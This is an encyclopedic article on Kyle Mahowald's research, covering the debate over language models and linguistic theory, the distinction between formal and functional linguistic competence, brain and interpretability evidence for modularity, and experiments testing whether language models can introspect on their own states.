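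They also think the models' success weakens an old argument about learning. Any set of sentences is compatible with infinitely many grammars, so a learner needs some inductive bias, a tendency to prefer certain hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Many linguists concluded that children must be born with strict limits on the grammars they can consider. Modern neural networks have few such limits. As networks grow, their errors on new data may fall, then rise as they become able to memorise their training text, and then fall again. Large networks seem to be softly biased towards simple solutions. People may still have strict limits, but these are no longer logically necessary.

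Futrell and Mahowald reply to the second camp that grammatical structure is real even if no single circuit in a brain or a model corresponds to it. They borrow this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If we know that a person wants coffee, we can predict that they will walk to the café without using physics, and the concept of "subject" helps us predict sentences in much the same way. They concede that models need far more text than children do and that most of the evidence comes from English. Mahowald disclosed contract work for OpenAI that was unrelated to the article.

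Twenty-five commentaries accompanied it. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic systems that analyse strings of words, whereas human language relies on an internal system that builds hierarchical structures. In their April 2026 reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call this reasoning the "String Statistics Strawman". They point out that children also start from a stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that children can only represent sound. A grammar can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. This answers the claim that models cannot have grammatical structure in principle, but it takes experiments like the one on filler-gap constructions to find out whether they do. Bolhuis and colleagues also complained about AI's energy consumption, and Futrell and Mahowald answer that training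 a small research model at home costs about 36 cents in electricity.

Elliot Murphy and colleagues objected that models fail to capture basic principles of grammar. In one test, they told models that "glart" could mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald admit they chose an extreme example, but say that even as professional linguists they were unsure of the answer. Their more important reply is that judging a sentence explicitly is a different skill from using grammar. Gary Lupyan, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, supports them on this point in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), giving the example of his five-year-old, who speaks very well but cannot draw a syntax tree. "What counts is use!" he writes. He thinks that if a model uses language well without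 conforming to a theory of syntax, that counts against the theory. Futrell and Mahowald are more cautious, and still regard linguistic theory as the best description of what speakers know.

Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz were skeptical of that caution, calling the article's "centrism" an illusion. They also questioned its distinction between strict limits and soft preferences, arguing that every learner can consider only a fixed range of computable hypotheses. Futrell and Mahowald accept that every learner has such limits but consider the point trivial. Researchers were surprised by how little those limits determined what large networks learn.

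Philip Resnik raised the hardest objection to answer. If aliens learned to produce human language by reading everything ever written, the mechanisms in their heads need not resemble ours. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes, so similar abilities can have quite different causes. Futrell and Mahowald respond that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark they could examine freely, even where it differed from them. That is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their original article, that brains and models should tend to arrive at similar solutions because hard problems have few. They accept that this claim needs more research.

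According to Futrell and Mahowald, Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell wrote that Kallini and colleagues had found only two impossible languages harder for models to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that all of them were harder, although the overall difference was small for the hop languages. They add that people may not find impossible languages harder to learn either. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, German speakers learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

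Futrell and Mahowald see many of the remaining complaints, such as the reliance on English and written text, as gaps that further research could fill. They leave open whether models succeed because they have arrived at the structures that Chomsky's tradition describes. If so, they would count it as a striking victory for that tradition. For now, they think the models' success supports the rival view that people learn language largely from patterns of use, because the systems that finally worked came from the tradition that holds this view.

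## What does Mahowald argue about language and thought in AI?

Mahowald argues that an AI system can be good at language without being equally good at thinking. People usually judge how well someone thinks by what they say, and he says this habit misleads us about AI. He made the case to a general audience in 2022 with Anna Ivanova, then a doctoral student in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. Ivanova had led a 2020 brain-imaging study, which found that people understand computer code mainly with general-purpose reasoning areas of the brain.

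A Google engineer had just claimed that the company's LaMDA language model had a sense of self, because it wrote eloquently about its supposed feelings. In their Conversation article *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch*, Mahowald and Ivanova explained why such text is convincing. Listeners automatically build a picture of a speaker's goals, feelings and beliefs, which works well with people but misleads them when the speaker is a program. When they gave GPT-3 the opening "Peanut butter and pineapples", it continued with praise for the sweet and savoury combination, as if it had tasted it. It explained just as fluently that peanut butter and feathers taste great together because "they both have a nutty flavor".

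The same habit can harm people, because listeners often take a foreign accent or a stutter as a sign of low intelligence. Mahowald and Ivanova left open whether an AI could ever be sentient, but warned readers not to simply trust a model's account of its own feelings.

### Two kinds of competence

Mahowald and Ivanova were joint lead authors of *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, which they posted in January 2023 with Fedorenko, Kanwisher, Tenenbaum and Idan Blank of the University of California, Los Angeles. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published it in 2024. The paper describes two fallacies. The first is that anything good at language must be good at thinking. The second is that anything bad at thinking must be a bad model of language, so linguists can learn nothing from a chatbot that makes errors in logic. Each fallacy is the contrapositive of the other, so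 AI's enthusiasts and some of its harshest critics share an assumption.

To avoid it, the six researchers divide language skill into two kinds. One, formal linguistic competence, is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns. English speakers use it to recognize that "blick" could be a word and "bnick" could not, and to choose the verb form that goes with a plural subject.

Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world. "Water!" means different things when said by a thirsty person in a desert, a hiker who has spotted a hidden stream, and an impatient diner. A listener can't work out which meaning is intended from the grammar and has to consider the situation and the speaker's aims.

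A language model's skill with language can exceed its ability to reason, even on a single sentence. Language models are sensitive to the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but they had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics is too.

### Evidence from brains

The case for the distinction rests on studies of the human brain. To find a person's language network, researchers scan the brain while the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and look for areas that respond more to the sentences. They can then check whether those areas respond during other tasks. The network responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code, listen to music or work out what someone else is thinking. Mathematics and logic engage a separate set of areas called the multiple demand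 network, even when the problem is in words.

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Evidence on that comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language, typically after a stroke. Some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complex social situations. By contrast, people with semantic dementia can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange, even when tested with pictures.

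This is strong evidence that adults can think without a working language system. It is weaker evidence about whether they could have learned to think so well without language, because most people with aphasia had used language for decades before their illness. Mahowald and his co-authors acknowledge that babies learn new categories more easily when they hear names for them, and that children with delayed access to language are slower to develop social reasoning.

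Critics think this role for language is larger. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) questions whether language has as narrow a function in human thought as Fedorenko's work suggests, and proposes studying how people's experience of language affects their other abilities. *Language and Thought* (2025) uses language models to argue that strong powers of inference can arise from language alone. It presents this only as a possibility, since people no doubt learn about objects and causes partly without words.

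Others dispute the brain evidence. Murphy and Woolnough think this research relies too heavily on brain scans, while Forkel and Hagoort question the idea of separating formal from functional language use, as reported in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025).

### The verdict on models up to GPT-4

Mahowald and his co-authors judged that the models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English. One of their main pieces of evidence was BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "Bert knew what many writers find" and "Bert knew that many writers find", where only the first is grammatical. A model trained on roughly as much language as a child might encounter chose the grammatical sentence 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people.

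Functional competence was much less even. The researchers examined four skills that people need in ordinary conversation but that are not specific to language.

| Skill | Evidence that it is separate from language in people | Weakness in models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | It engages the multiple demand network | GPT-4 did well with small numbers but not large ones |
| World knowledge | People with semantic dementia lose it but can still speak | Models stated falsehoods, and gave different answers when users reworded a question |
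| Situation tracking | It engages the default network, which also follows stories without words | Models could produce "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." |
| Social reasoning | It engages the theory of mind network | Small changes to stories about false beliefs pushed scores below chance |

They attributed the gap to training. Predicting the next word had been enough to teach models grammar, but functional skills often needed something more, such as further training on human ratings or a connection to a calculator. They did not claim that a system trained on language could not acquire such skills. More speculatively, they proposed that models that use language as people do would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for the two competences.

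Developers could build in the separation by joining a language model to other components, which the researchers called architectural modularity. A single network could instead develop specialised parts during training, which they called emergent modularity. They conceded that a system without this division could in theory behave the same way.

### How has the argument aged?

The table is now out of date. GPT-4 had trouble multiplying large numbers, but by late 2026 AI systems had proved major open conjectures, so weak mathematics can no longer serve as the standard example of a fluent system that reasons badly.

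The explanation based on training has held up better. Hanna and colleagues attribute the marked improvement in reasoning to intensive training after the word-prediction stage, which is roughly what Mahowald and his co-authors said would be necessary. Their proposal about separate mechanisms is harder to check, because a large network that reasons well may or may not have developed specialised parts, and researchers have to look inside it to find out.

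Hanna and colleagues did this with five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used formal tasks, such as choosing the plural of an invented word, and functional ones, such as remembering which box holds an apple. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task almost unaided. To test a candidate, they ran it on a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" while the rest of the network received activity from "The key on the cabinet". They then calculated

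faithfulness = (circuit's score − altered score) / (full model's score − altered score)

where the altered score is the whole model's score when it receives only the altered phrase. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and they required at least 0.85.

If models had something like the human language network, the circuits for different formal tasks should share many connections, but they shared few. On a scale where 1 means identical circuits, the median overlap between two formal tasks was 0.15, barely higher than the 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between tasks of different kinds. The scores were low even between tasks of the same kind, so they support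 the proposal only modestly.

AlKhamissi and colleagues had earlier reported finding a language network in models by using the neuroscientists' contrast between sentences and made-up words. Switching off the neurons in this network damaged the models' language. Hanna and colleagues object that some neurons are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. The contrast would tend to pick out these neurons, and switching them off would damage almost any ability.

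A later study, with Fedorenko as one of its senior authors, avoids much of this problem and finds a sharper division. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, and estimated each neuron's importance as

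importance = (activity on original − activity on altered version) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

The most important 0.1% of neurons for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks of the same type and 3.0% between tasks of different types. The team then disrupted one task's key neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on tasks of the same type and by 2.5 on the rest. Disrupting the language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on non-language tasks.

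This is good evidence for emergent modularity, but it also counts against the original two-way division. Han and colleagues point out that "functional" competence groups together kinds of reasoning that use different neurons in models and different networks in people. The study doesn't show that a model needs this separation to reason well. GPT-2, which failed the reasoning tasks, had only the broad split between language and everything else, but it differs from the newer models in many other ways. The researchers also chose tasks that the models could already do. They had no brain scans for many of these tasks, so they assigned some to the human brain network they expected to be involved.

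The distinction has also helped researchers compare models with brains. They can partly predict a person's brain activity from a model's internal activity, and as the model trains, the accuracy of these predictions starts to differ between the left and right hemispheres. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that this difference tracks the model's formal competence better than its functional competence.

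### Can a model report on itself?

In 2025 Mahowald began testing whether language models can reliably describe their own states, working with Siyuan Song of UT Austin and Jennifer Hu, then at Harvard. If models could do this, developers could ask a system what information it has instead of inspecting it, and linguists could ask models for acceptability judgments, as they ask people.

Grammar is a convenient test case because researchers can use a model's sentence probabilities to see what it has learned, without asking it questions. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared these probabilities with 21 open models' answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" Some of the sentence pairs came from Mahowald's earlier survey of *Linguistic Inquiry*.

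A match between the two measures alone would not show introspection, because any two models that have learned English will tend to agree. The researchers therefore tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point, and found that they did not. The models were fairly accurate on both measures, but the correlation between the two was never above 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

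The researchers acknowledge that other models might do better. For linguists, the finding is further evidence that judging a sentence is a different skill from using grammar.

Whether a model can introspect also depends on the definition. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Their example was temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. A model might write a sentence, notice that it is strange, and correctly report a high temperature.

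In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald, joined by the UT Austin philosopher Harvey Lederman, consider this too permissive. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but only by reading an instrument that anyone could read. Under their definition, introspection must give information about a system's internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

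They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its text, and did no better than chance at either.

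*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by another team, reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would behave, although the skill does not transfer easily between models or tasks. Both findings could be right, since a system might predict its own behaviour without having access to its temperature or its grammar.

Mahowald has since found some evidence of introspection himself. He and Lederman first circulated the study as "Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used a method that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had introduced for planting a "thought" in a model. The experimenter compares the model's internal activity on a prompt about bread, say, with its activity on a neutral prompt, and adds the difference while the model runs:

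new activity = old activity + α × (activity for the concept − neutral activity)

Here α sets the strength. The researchers told the model that they would inject a thought in half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

They tried 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. At the best layer of the network, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection. But the models rarely identified the concept, with success rates of at most 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

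Further experiments separated detecting a thought from naming it. When the injection stopped before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while right ones could take more than 40. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. The right word comes up later because the injection keeps pushing the text towards that topic. They compare this to an influential theory in psychology that people often make up explanations for what goes on in their own minds.

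Some of the apparent detection is just a greater tendency to say yes. At one setting, Qwen also claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than it made either of these claims, so this bias does not seem to explain the whole effect.

In the first version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald went further and argued that the models had direct access to their own states, because the models were more likely to report an injection in themselves than in another model. They later found that the prompt about the other model was longer, and that Qwen's advantage disappeared when the prompt about itself was similarly long. A different test with short prompts still showed some advantage, but they say they are now less confident that the models have direct access.

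They note that accurate introspection could help people inspect AI systems, while the ability to detect interference could make a model more aware of its situation. Introspection might also matter for AI welfare, because according to some theories of consciousness, a system with access to its own states is conscious. They take no position on whether their results show the kind of access these theories require.

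### Understanding, fear and desire

As language models have improved, Mahowald has come to credit them with more than he did in 2022. In the 2024 paper, he and his co-authors called the models' functional competence "patchy". In their April 2026 reply to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald say it is "hard to maintain" that frontier models do not understand language at all, now that people can have long, coherent conversations with them. They think the models have mastered normal usage, though the models may understand language differently from people. This is compatible with the warning about LaMDA, since a system could understand language without having feelings.

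Futrell and Mahowald also disagree with researchers who think large networks are too complex to explain. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could explain how a network recognises a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. They reply that linguists have spent decades developing useful concepts to describe language, itself a complex ability, and that these concepts already help to explain what language models do.

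Futrell and Mahowald end with the "atmosphere of fear and desire" around AI. Several commentators had pointed out the irony of borrowing their title from a film about nuclear war. Futrell and Mahowald think the comparison is apt. They expect AI to affect humanity significantly, partly in ways nobody can anticipate, and see a potential for harm. They think making the AI age "go well" will take a great deal of research and effort, as avoiding catastrophe did in the atomic age.

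They are optimistic about what models can teach us about language, and they want to keep that optimism separate from judgments about the technology. They favour open models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose training other researchers can examine, and think methods from linguistics and cognitive science can contribute to AI safety. They do not recommend any particular laws or limits on AI development.
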